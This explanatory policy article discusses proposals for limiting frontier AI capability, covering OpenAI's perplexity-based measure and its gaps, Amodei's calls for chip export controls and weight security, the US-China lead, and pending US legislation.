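OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, would not be enough on its own, and OpenAI suggests combining it with other evaluations. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A lab could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while using later training to make its model far better at hacking.

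### Developers outside the rules

Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers down, since American law can't make them wait. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation. He estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

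These measures could give defenders more time before a Chinese lab matches a withheld American model. But they take effect slowly and do nothing about weights that Chinese companies have already published. A six-month lead would easily outlast a two-month preview. The margin would be smaller if American labs also had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in research, because the wait could shrink the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

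An agreement with China would reach further than any of this. Amodei supports international coordination and welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the White House arranged with Beijing in September. Each country can use the hotline to warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't commit either to hold back a model. Such a commitment would also have to cover publishing weights, which Chinese companies seem unlikely to accept while the United States is trying to cut off their supply of chips.

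In early December, the rules for American companies were still only proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some lawmakers think they are too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of some regulation, but Trump can still veto it.
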